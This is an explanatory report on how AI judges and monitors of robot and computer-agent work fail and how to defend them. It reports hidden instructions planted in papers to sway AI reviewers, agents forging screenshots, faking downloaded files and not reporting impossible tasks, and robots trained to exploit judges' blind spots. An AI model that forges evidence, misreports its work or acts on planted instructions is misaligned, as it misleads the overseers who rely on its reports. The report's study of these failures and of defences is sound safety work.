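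More importantly, attackers can now use words. Writing an instruction where a model will read it is about as simple as knocking over a sign, so by the sceptics' own argument we should expect people to try it, and some have. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers, with authors from 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to judge them favourably. The instructions were in white or tiny text so that human readers would not notice them. This was an attack on text extraction more than on vision, and nobody showed that it had changed a decision. But it is a real case of people trying to mislead an AI judge, and they had an obvious motive and needed no technical skill.

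The sceptics are probably right that few attackers will calculate pixel changes while easier methods exist, so the owner of the tray camera has good reason to worry first about replaced recordings, written notes and moved cubes. Someone may still attack the judge, particularly once payment depends on its verdict.

### What incident records leave out

Most of the incidents above became known because something went wrong outside the monitoring system. The Arup employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office. Analysts found Stuxnet because a customer in Iran complained that computers kept restarting, not because anyone at Natanz doubted the readings. A successful spoof that causes no financial loss or computer crash may never be recorded.

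Counts of incidents are hard to interpret. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, said that banks had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023. Banks may have faced more deepfakes, or they may have started looking for them. A vendor's count also includes its detector's false alarms and omits the deepfakes the detector missed. Counts can also be too high because a bank or an employee may prefer to blame a convincing deepfake for a failure that had a more ordinary cause.

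A lack of recorded attacks on visual judges is similarly weak evidence. Many robot judges work inside laboratories, where few outsiders have a motive to interfere, and if an attack makes a judge wrongly report that an object is "in the tray", the error looks like an ordinary mistake. Zhang and colleagues at RAND estimate that the military could often fix a model within days or weeks of noticing an attack, but they write that the time it takes to notice depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

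The owner can work out in advance how many spot checks to make. If someone has falsified one run in 1,000 and the owner inspects 100 randomly chosen trays by hand, the chance of finding a false verdict is about 10%. If 300 such inspections found none, the owner could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of runs have a false verdict. The owner would have to look in the tray itself before anyone could move the cube, because reviewing the same recording would repeat the error.

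## How trained AI systems affect the images used to judge them

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's judgments of short video clips instead of a hand-written score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand learned to move in front of an object without taking hold of it, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position.

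This could happen without any plan to deceive because the reward came from people's choices between pairs of clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested this method on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. From a single camera, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it, so people's choices rewarded both. This is an early case of what the theory calls deceptive inflation. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. They gave no figures, so the case shows that training can produce a misleading pose but not how often it does.

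The robot hand is an example of reward exploitation, in which training favours behaviour that the judge overrates. The images are genuine, and the remedy is a better judge or a better view. In forgery, the system makes a false image and submits it as evidence, so examining that image more closely may not help. Training can also shift the mix of failures towards ones that the judge tends to miss, even if the judge plays no part in training and so never rewards a misleading pose. The judge's old miss rate then no longer applies.

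### Ordinary judging errors

Today's visual judges can make the same kind of mistake as the people in 2017. In one *FailBench* recording, a robot was supposed to pick up some grapes, but its gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's jaws, while two other cameras showed them still on the table. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, received all three views and answered "success". Extra cameras help little if the judge doesn't compare their images. In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the same model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the empty bowl.

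Specialised training has not solved the problem. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five models trained to detect robot failures with the general models they were built from. Each trained model did worse on average than its general model, although two of the differences were negligible. A majority vote of the three best judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone.

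Newer judges do better on robots that appeared in their training data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested a specialised judge on 268 recordings of a robot model from its training data, where it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the same recordings with fewer pictures of each attempt, and the difference could be chance. On 459 recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the specialised judge's score fell to 78.2%. Chen also had one person label 200 videos from the public, and 65 were too ambiguous to call a success or a failure, so even a perfect judge could not have given a reliable answer for them.

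The size of the errors also varies. *RoboReward* had 22 models score 2,831 recordings on a scale from one to five. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, but by only 0.28 on one collection of recordings and by 1.37 on another. Testing a judge on one robot may therefore tell an owner little about how accurate it will be on another.

These errors matter more when the judge's scores are used to train the robot. *RoboReward* trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from a person, from the paper's own specialised judge or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, then gave each trained controller 20 trials per task.

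| Source of reward | Toy monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Person | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| RoboReward 8B | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

With so few trials, the gap between 10 and 15 successes could be chance, but the gap between 2 and 15 is too large for that. Training on scores from Gemini, the model that gave full marks to a monkey held above the towel, barely improved performance on that task. Success rates alone don't show whether the arm learned to fail in ways that looked good or just learned little.

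In simulation, robots trained with judges that scored recordings more accurately performed better, with a correlation of 0.83. This does not establish that an accurate judge is safe to train on, even if the robot's success rate rises.

### Training that opens the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that passes both of these checks. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained its controller on scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot videos. In a "wrong-object failure", the arm opened the upper drawer and left the middle one closed or not open far enough. For comparison, they trained other copies of the controller on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the trained controllers on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

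| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Physical robot: success | Physical robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's scores made the arm better at the task but also made it open the wrong drawer far more often. Training on the simulator's record improved task performance without that increase. Everything else was the same, so the reward must be the cause. On the physical robot, the difference in wrong-drawer openings between the two rewards was 14.2 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25), so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

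The video clearly showed that the wrong drawer was open, and the arm hid nothing from the camera, but Robometer still misjudged it. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. It seems to detect that a drawer has opened without checking which drawer the instruction named.

This is hard to see from Robometer's overall accuracy. Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but when the failure is a wrong-drawer run, the figure is 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure is higher because most failures are obvious ones in which the arm achieves little.

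The same pattern explains why the two outcomes rise together. In an idealised form of training that penalises the controller for straying from its original behaviour, the probability of each run changes in proportion to

e^(r/β)

where r is the run's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all runs. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose every run scored exactly the average for its type and β were 0.5. Successes would then rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. These figures are close to the measured ones, although β is chosen here for illustration, so the match doesn't test the theory.

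The researchers tested the theory by predicting results before training. In a second task, the robot arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one beside it. The controller chose a cube mainly by position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. The theory therefore predicted that training would go wrong only when the wrong cube stood in the favoured position. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of runs in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two arrangements tested. Across both tasks, the method correctly predicted the results of all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

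The problem also occurred with a more accurate judge. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, training on scores from RoboReward 8B, the most accurate of the 22 models in its own benchmark, increased wrong-drawer runs by 11.6 points. After reading a sample of errors, Navasardyan and colleagues had the impression that judges mostly catch a robot acting on the wrong object but miss subtler physical failures. Their impression came mainly from one general-purpose model, whereas Robometer and RoboReward 8B are specialised scorers, so both findings may be right. The drawer experiment would be worth running with a general-purpose judge.

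One repair worked without labelled runs. After each simulated run, the researchers returned every object that the instruction did not mention to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. An arm that had opened only the upper drawer therefore got no credit. On the physical robot, controllers trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the right one in 18.3%. The repair needs a simulator, because nobody can go back and film a real run with some of the objects unmoved.

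### Fewer failures that are harder to see

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) closely matches the tray example. A simulated arm must put a four-centimetre cube in a tray whose rim stands two centimetres above its floor. A VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, uses the final image from a low front camera to judge whether the arm has succeeded. In a hovering failure, the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray floor. If the bottom of the cube is below the rim, the rim can hide the gap.

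The controller was a simple program with a few adjustable settings, such as where to lower the cube, how far, and whether to let go. In each round it made 100 attempts with randomly drawn settings. The researchers kept the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes and adjusted the program to favour similar settings. They recorded the VLM's verdicts but did not use them in training. Five rounds, repeated 20 times, gave 10,000 attempts, which they compared with 10,000 by an untrained controller.

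| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovering failures | 1,592 | 175 |
| Hovering failures the judge accepted | 497 (31%) | 86 (49%) |
| Accepted with the cube at or above the rim | 66 of 1,093 (6%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |
| Accepted with the cube below the rim | 431 of 499 (86%) | 82 of 91 (90%) |

Training removed most hovers of both kinds, which cut the number the judge missed from 497 to 86. However, it removed 92% of the high hovers, which the judge nearly always caught, and only 82% of the low ones, which the judge nearly always missed. Low hovers therefore rose from 31% to 52% of the total, and the judge's miss rate on hovers rose from 31% to 49%.

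The judge hardly changed its behaviour. If it had kept its original miss rates for high and low hovers, the new mix alone would have raised the overall miss rate to about 48%. An owner who measured a 31% miss rate before training and assumed it still held would have expected the judge to miss about 55 of the 175 hovers, but it missed 86.

The owner is still much better off after training, because the judge misses a hover in about one of every 116 attempts instead of one in 20. The increase in the share of hovers that the judge misses matters when somebody uses it to find the remaining failures, for example to decide which recordings a person should check. That person would never see about half of the hovers.

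The theory of deceptive inflation gave no reason to expect misleading poses unless someone trains on the judge's verdicts or uses them to choose between controllers. Guan and colleagues found another way that a similar result can arise, but part of it may be specific to their controller. The controller used the same height setting whether or not it released the cube, so as it learned to release cubes low in the tray, it also held the cubes it didn't release lower. The researchers had also capped the probability of release at 98%, and training reached that cap, so the controller kept hold of the cube in about 2% of attempts no matter how much it had learned.

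A control experiment supports this caution. When the researchers adjusted the program to fit all of its attempts, good and bad, success stayed at 67%, but the judge's miss rate on hovers still rose to 41%. More than half of the increase came from the fitting procedure rather than from learning to succeed. Selecting successes added 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 15.8. Guan and colleagues established the full effect for only one judge, one task and one camera position, and they note that a neural network controller might behave differently. The judge also saw only the final picture, while a video might have shown that the gripper never opened.

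The study shows how a careful test can miss a weakness. The researchers first tested the judge on a fixed set of failures from this camera position. It accepted none of them, so they labelled it as having no blind spot there. However, all the hovers in that set were above the rim. When the researchers later posed the arm at both heights in the same 40 scenes, the judge accepted none of the 160 high hovers but 148 of the 160 low ones. The label "hovering" had covered both heights, although they look quite different on camera.

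In other experiments, the researchers let a judge choose the training examples, which allows reward exploitation. An older model, Qwen3-VL-8B, often accepted attempts in which the arm had left the cube on the table behind the tray. After training on its verdicts, the arm left the cube there in 15.4% of attempts and succeeded in 75.8%. The researchers then repeated the training with the judge's errors shuffled, so that it wrongly accepted the same number of failures in each round but did not favor any particular type. The arm then left the cube behind the tray in 1.2% of attempts and succeeded in 92.8%. Consistent errors did far more harm than the same number of scattered ones, as Everitt and colleagues' distinction between corruption and noise would suggest.

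This was the worst of eight combinations of judge, task and camera. The researchers had identified a blind spot beforehand in seven of the combinations. In six of those seven, training on the judge's verdicts still reduced the failures the judge tended to miss, though usually by less than training on the true outcomes did. Asking the judge about a second camera view before accepting a run raised success in the worst case from 75.6% to 94.0%. Requiring more confidence from the judge was less dependable. In one setting it lowered success from 91.4% to 72.8%, because the judge rejected about two thirds of the real successes in a test set.

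### Forged screenshots

A robot arm normally can't edit its recordings, but a computer-use agent can create image files. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 long computer tasks, such as finding a fault on a monitoring dashboard and correcting the settings behind it. The agents had to submit screenshots as evidence of what they had done.

Every agent received a rule against fabrication. It prohibited drawing pictures that imitated an application, listed acceptable ways to take a real screenshot and warned that the checker would detect fakes. An agent that could not take a screenshot could leave a short note explaining why and lose only the points for that item, whereas a confirmed fake scored zero for the whole task. Li and colleagues call leaving a note cost-free, which isn't quite right because the agent still lost points.

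Some agents submitted fake images anyway. The researchers classified 1,735 failed runs by three models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Synthesized images were the main problem in 17.6% of these failures, or about 305 runs, which is about 14% of all 2,209 runs the three models made. Misreading the screen accounted for less than 4% of the failures.

The researchers also measured how much a judge would miss by looking only at the submitted results. Such a judge passed GPT-5.5 on 61 of 114 tasks (53.5%). A second judge, which could also open files, read logs and follow the agent's actions, passed it on 38 (33.3%). For the four OpenAI models compared, pass rates were between 10.3 and 20.2 percentage points lower with the second judge.

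Forged images explain only part of this drop. The audit also covered other shortcuts, such as typing in the expected measurements, running a fake service that produced them, or presenting pieces of one screenshot as several views. It graded how the agent had worked as well, so a run could fail without involving a shortcut. Li and colleagues attributed 35.2% of all failures to shortcuts, and synthesized images accounted for half of those.

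Shortcuts accounted for 46% of GPT-5.5's failures and about 30% of Claude Opus 4.7's, while GPT-5.4 more often stopped too early. These results don't cover the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released. GPT-5.5 was also the auditing judge, and people spot-checked its verdicts. A fake good enough to fool the judge would count as a pass, so the true number of shortcuts may be higher.

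These forgeries are a form of measurement tampering, because the agent produced false evidence of an outcome. The auditing judge could check the screenshots against the real desktop, but a monitor that received only the agent's screenshots would have had nothing to compare them with.

Agents also fabricate evidence that isn't visual. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that had become impossible, for example because a file-reading tool was broken. In that situation, agents failed to report the problem in anywhere from 27.5% of runs (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi K2). When a download failed, some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the real one. Instructions against this behaviour reduced it only a little. These models are older than the ones in *WeaveBench*, but the circumstances are similar, in that an agent has to submit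 something it can't obtain honestly and makes a substitute.

Such behaviour isn't inevitable. The Truthgate experiments, which a later section covers, found a low rate of record tampering.

### Evidence of intent

The tray study provides almost no evidence about intent. Its controller was a few numbers with no representation of the camera or the judge, and in the main experiment the judge's verdicts never affected it. The low hovers arose by accident from the geometry and from how the program fitted its settings.

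The drawer results can also be explained without intent. Luo and colleagues could predict which failures would increase from the scores alone, without assuming that the controller knew anything about Robometer. Similarly, the 2017 robot hand probably moved to a place that the camera happened to show badly, and people's choices then rewarded it for staying there. More evidence of this kind would strengthen the case that training on an imperfect judge is risky, but it would not show that robots try to deceive their judges.

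*WeaveBench* is more relevant. An agent doesn't draw an imitation of an application window by accident, and these agents had read a rule that described and prohibited the act. To imitate a screenshot, the agent must have represented what a real one would look like. It is less clear that the agent aimed to give anyone a false belief. It may have learned to produce every file a task asks for, and treated the picture as one more file. Guo and colleagues avoid the question of intent by defining deception as a final report that suggests success when the record of the agent's actions shows failure. That definition is useful for counting cases, but it also covers an agent that sincerely misunderstood what had happened.

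An agent's written reasoning could help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses verbalized metagaming, its term for a model reasoning about how somebody will grade or reward it. If an agent reasoned this way just before forging a screenshot, that would be fairly strong evidence that it had the judge in mind. The absence of such reasoning would be weak evidence that it didn't, because a model need not write down everything that influences it. In a correction six days after publication, OpenAI added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

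A more direct test would tell some agents that a judge will see only their screenshots and others that it will see the whole run, then compare how often each group forges evidence. The *WeaveBench* agents all received the same warning, so their results can't show whether the risk of detection affected how often they forged evidence.

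## Trials of defences that make perception harder to fool

An owner who can't keep false images away from a monitor can try to make the monitor harder to mislead. Published defences of this kind often look strong at first, so their results mean little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to break them.

### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. Real attackers may learn about a defence from a paper, a leak or their own failed attempts, so testing without adaptive attacks can badly overstate the protection.

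The defence "ensemble everything everywhere" failed such a test. It combines a classifier's internal readings of a picture at several noisy resolutions, and it appeared to classify 62% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced these figures to 11% and 14% using standard adaptive attacks within a budget of 8/255.

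The defence had hidden much of the weakness without removing it. Attack software usually follows the gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. The defence's randomness and averaging made the gradient misleading, so ordinary attacks stalled even though damaging changes still existed. The evaluators also had to correct results in an earlier version of their report, because a bug had made the changes they used ten times larger than the defence allowed.

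*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence that kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by half the full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn any picture plain grey, so the high score meant that the attack had malfunctioned, which is a warning sign of misleading gradients.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns:

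1. Take a batch of training pictures and find changes within the budget that increase the model's error as much as possible.
2. Adjust the model's weights to reduce its error on the altered pictures.
3. Repeat with newly calculated changes, because the adjusted model has different weaknesses.

In symbols, the procedure looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training pictures, of

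max L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

where the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget. Here f(x + δ; θ) is the model's output for the altered picture, y is the correct answer and L measures the error. Calculating the worst change exactly is impractical, so developers approximate it in a few steps.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied this to object detectors. They put a patch at a random position on about half of the objects in each training picture, kept only the parts of the patch the model was most sensitive to, and added a faint change to the whole picture. They tested how well the trained detectors found people, using the 2019 patch design and AdvTexture and AdvCaT, two patterns that cover the wearer's whole outfit. The attacker had white-box access to the defended detector. The clothing tests used computer-generated figures placed in photographs.

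The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of one widely used detector, Faster R-CNN.

| Training | Photographs, no attack | Patch | Generated figures, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Against faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered the score on ordinary photographs by less than one point. Ten other defences, most of which try to filter out the patch or its effects, scored no more than 6% against either kind of clothing. PBCAT's gains varied more on two other detectors. On FCOS, it raised the score against the patch only from 53.9% to 58.0%, and DN-DETR with PBCAT still scored 16.8% against AdvTexture.

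Training on patches alone gave no protection, even against patches. Faster R-CNN trained this way scored 35.4%, slightly below the ordinary detector. Also training on the faint change to the whole picture raised the score to 72.8%. An owner therefore can't assume that training on the expected attack will be enough.

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the earlier method that used only faint changes. The finished detector needs no extra time per picture. Training has to start from an image network that has already been adversarially trained, and the 44 hours don't include that earlier training. No such network was available for the YOLO family, which many of the physical attack studies targeted, so Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT on YOLO detectors.

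The researchers also ran the detector on four real videos of people in adversarial clothing, and it found the wearers in most frames. This was a weaker test than the simulated one because the clothing's designers, who supplied the videos, had presumably made the patterns to fool other detectors.

### Robust vision-language models

A VLM's vision encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language model can use. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that image attacks do most of their damage in the encoder. They tried several encoders in LLaVA, a small open model, and measured its accuracy on questions about pictures. The strongest attack had white-box access and a budget of 8/255.

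| Version of LLaVA | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary encoder, later retrained to resist attacks (FARE) | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with adversarial training from the start | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Same encoder, with adversarial training of the other parts too | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The best version lost about five percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures and still got most attacked ones wrong. Adversarial training of LLaVA with its ordinary encoder reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack at zero. As with PBCAT, the training helped only when the image network was already robust.

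Adding random noise to each picture before LLaVA answered made the ordinary version about as hard to fool as the robust versions. This held even when the attacker designed changes to the picture to survive noise, but Malik and colleagues say it does not hold against a fully adaptive attacker.

Refinements to encoder retraining have brought much smaller gains. At the same budget, question-answering accuracy was 1.4 percentage points higher with the method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) than with FARE.

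These averages may not apply to a model that judges a robot's work. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) notes that evaluations of such defences report overall performance and don't check whether attacks especially damage a model's ability to recognise how objects relate to one another. The judge needs this ability to tell whether a cube is in a tray or beside it.

### Finding and removing patches

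Another approach is to find the suspicious region, paint over it and run an ordinary detector on the result. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, nine of which work roughly this way, on 94,000 pictures with patches. Across 11 detectors, average precision was 31% without a defence and about 76% with each of the best three. Of those three, NutNet took 71 milliseconds per picture, while PAD took about 30 seconds, which is too slow for live video.

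The removers helped much less against patches that looked like ordinary pictures. NAPGuard, another of the best three, added only 2.8 points against one such attack. The natural-looking patches were also weaker, leaving precision above 70% with no defence, so an attacker who wants to evade a remover may have to use a weaker patch.

A defence that removes patches can also erase the wrong thing. When Zheng and colleagues filmed printed patches, several other defences overtook PAD because it often mistook people for patches and painted over them. On a surveillance camera, that error hides people from the detector, which is what the attacker wants. Accuracy at locating patches is also a poor measure of protection, because NAPGuard located them best but NutNet was better at preventing successful attacks.

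Adaptive attacks got past many of the removers, although PAD held up fairly well. With Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard averaged about 86% in Zheng's main tests but only 47% against the adaptive patch attack in the PBCAT study. The two studies used different patches and pictures, so the attacker's knowledge of the defence may not explain the whole gap.

### A guarantee from masks

*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defence that can guarantee an answer whatever the patch looks like. Unlike randomized smoothing, its guarantee covers any change, but only inside one region of limited size.

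Suppose the cube is beside the tray, so the right answer is "no", and somebody has put a sticker in the top left of the picture. The defence has four masks. Each blanks out one quarter of the picture plus a small margin, so at least one completely covers the sticker wherever it is. Suppose also that without the sticker, the judge would answer "no" under every mask and every pair of masks.

The defence first applies each mask to a separate copy of the image. The top-left mask hides the sticker, so the judge must answer "no" to that copy. The other three copies still show the sticker. If the judge answers "yes" to all three, a simple vote would favour the attacker by three to one.

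PatchCleanser instead tests each minority answer by adding a second mask. The sticker stays hidden in the top-left copy, so the answer for that copy stays "no" under every second mask, and the defence returns "no". If only one copy had produced a "yes", adding the top-left mask would have changed it to "no", and the defence would have kept the majority answer. The judge can't answer "yes" to all four copies, because one never shows the sticker, so the final answer is "no" whatever the attacker prints.

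Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition with the right answer. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that it is a lower limit on accuracy under attack. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, and an accuracy of 83.9% on unaltered pictures. Their own method uses only one round of masks, and they report 75.5% certified accuracy and 84.5% on unaltered pictures. The argument above depends on the second round, so 62.1% is the safer figure until other researchers have checked the one-round rule.

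Certification is much harder when a small detail determines the answer. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser, used with an ordinary classifier, certified only 4.8% of traffic sign pictures, because one mask could hide the digits of a speed limit. Training on masked pictures raised the certified share to 60.0% for a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. Accuracy on unaltered signs was 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary classifier with no defence.

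The tray could be an even harder case for PatchCleanser. If one mask can hide the whole cube, the rest of the picture may not show where the cube is. A cautious judge would answer "no" to that masked copy and keep answering "no" whichever second mask was added. PatchCleanser would then return "no" even for a real success.

Certified accuracy is also measured on clean test pictures with known answers, but a monitor in use may receive a picture that already contains a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that earlier masking methods can't certify a picture once a patch has changed the model's answer. Their method, which uses up to four masks at once, certified 35.1% of such pictures for a patch covering about 0.5% of the image and 24.8% for one covering 2%. Certifying the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds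 each.

### Checks across time, views and sensors

A monitor can also compare several observations of the same event. Suppose three cameras each miss 10% of the arm's failures, and the owner accepts a run only if all three views show success. If the errors were independent, the system would accept 0.1% of failures. But if the gripper blocks all three views in 5% of failures, the system will accept at least 5%, or at least 50 times as many. The rule also increases false alarms. If each camera independently rejects 5% of successes, the system will reject about 14%.

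Cameras at very different angles are less likely to be fooled at the same time. In Zheng's trials with printed patches, defended detectors did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on. A second camera well to the side might therefore detect what the first one misses, although it would help less against clothing with a pattern on every side.

Comparing frames over time can expose impossible changes, such as a cube that jumps into the tray between frames, but not a gap that was hidden throughout. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that earlier readings may also help when two sensors disagree and nothing else shows which is wrong. The study found the combined system very sensitive to attacks on its camera, so adding radar had not made it safe. It leaves for future work the question of how much delay and computation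 consistency checks would add.

According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving vehicles, attacks mainly change what an object appears to be when they target cameras, its apparent shape or position when they target lidar, and its apparent motion when they target radar. A comparison between sensors has to be detailed enough to detect such changes. In a case study in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025), an attacker moved a pedestrian farther away in the lidar data. The false position still lined up with the pedestrian in the camera image, so a simple overlap check would have missed the change. Comparing how objects were arranged in each sensor's data exposed it.

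Sensors can also agree on something false. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), simulated false evidence that matched in camera and lidar data misled a combined system in 85.5% of attempts across 400 scenes. A scale under the tray would not share the cameras' blind spot, though the arm could still distort the reading by pressing down.

### Stopping when visibility is poor

A judge that can't see the gap could decline to answer and call a person, but current models seldom do so unprompted. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, made 1,404 pairs of videos in which one change, such as an obstruction, made the outcome impossible to determine. They scored 16 VLMs on answering correctly when the outcome could be determined and abstaining when it couldn't. The best score was 0.292.

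The models' internal values often contained the missing information. A simple classifier reading those values could rank an unanswerable video above an answerable one up to 91% of the time. An owner with access to them might use this signal to stop the robot.

Asking for caution also causes unnecessary stops. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions with obstructed views. No model exceeded 55% on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were justified) and recall (the share of unanswerable cases in which it abstained). Suppose the gap is hidden in 100 of 1,000 runs and a judge reaches 55% on both. It would stop 100 runs, 45 of them needlessly, and still give a verdict on 45 runs it couldn't properly see.

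Training can encourage abstention, but *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports false abstention rates from 3.5% to 25% across its configurations. The wording of the abstention option may also help. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) simulated fog and murky water on 1,000 images. It found that abstention tracked the loss of accuracy more closely when the option gave poor visibility as the reason, whereas one model was slow to choose a generic "I don't know". The models tested had only two to five billion parameters.

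With a separate blur check, as discussed for *RoboSpoof*, the system would not have to rely on the judge's caution. An attacker could still force repeated stops by obscuring the lens, so the owner needs enough people to handle the stops.

### Choosing between defences

| Defence | Guarantee | Coverage | Accuracy lost on unaltered input | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBCAT | None | Patches and patterned clothing | 0.8 points on photographs | 44 hours of training on eight cards, nothing extra per picture |
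| Robust encoder and training in LLaVA | None | Faint changes up to 8/255 | 5.1 points | Very large-scale training, nothing extra per picture |
| NutNet | None | Patches unlike ordinary picture content | May erase harmless areas | 71 milliseconds per picture |
| PatchCleanser | Yes, for certified pictures | One patch of a stated size | 0.9 points on ImageNet, 5.5 on traffic signs with masked training | Up to 666 model runs per picture with 36 masks |
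| Several views or sensors | Only if few enough are false | Errors that the sensors don't share | More false alarms if any one can reject a run | Extra equipment and processing |
| Abstaining | None | Poor visibility that the model recognises | 3.5% to 25% false abstention in one study | Little computing, but people's time |

Certified defences need the most computation per picture and give the narrowest protection. Zhou and colleagues report that two leading methods could not certify any picture against two patches that each covered about 5% of it. When Zheng and colleagues tested certified defences for detectors against one known attack, the defences scored about 70%, compared with more than 85% for NutNet. An owner who expects determined attackers may still prefer a certified defence, because NutNet's score could fall once somebody designs a patch against it.

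*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single mechanism can deal with every attack. For the tray, a well-placed second camera or a scale would probably be a better first purchase than 666 runs of a large VLM, because either could also catch the arm's ordinary failures.

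## Ways to secure the source of images and sound

An AI judge that interprets images and sound correctly can still misjudge today's run if someone gives it yesterday's recording. To guard against this, the system's owner can protect the camera or microphone and the path the data takes, or keep a separate record to compare the data with.

### Signed capture

A digital signature lets the owner of the tray camera check whether a file came from that camera and whether anyone has changed it since. The steps are the same for pictures, video and sound:

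1. The camera calculates a hash of the recording, a short number that depends on every bit of the file. With a modern hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.
2. The camera signs the hash with its private key, a secret number stored in a protected chip.
3. It sends the recording, the signature and a certificate, in which an authority such as the manufacturer vouches that the matching public key belongs to a genuine camera.
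4. The verifier recalculates the hash from the file it received, uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash, and checks that the certificate is still valid.

If x is the recording, H(x) its hash and k the private key, the signature is Sign(k, H(x)). Someone who replaces x with another file x′ would need Sign(k, H(x′)), which they can't produce without k.

A valid signature therefore shows that a device holding this key signed exactly this file, but not that the scene was genuine. If somebody lays a photograph of a cube in the tray, or the arm holds the cube just above the tray, the camera will sign an accurate picture of a misleading scene. A microphone will likewise sign a recording of a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker.

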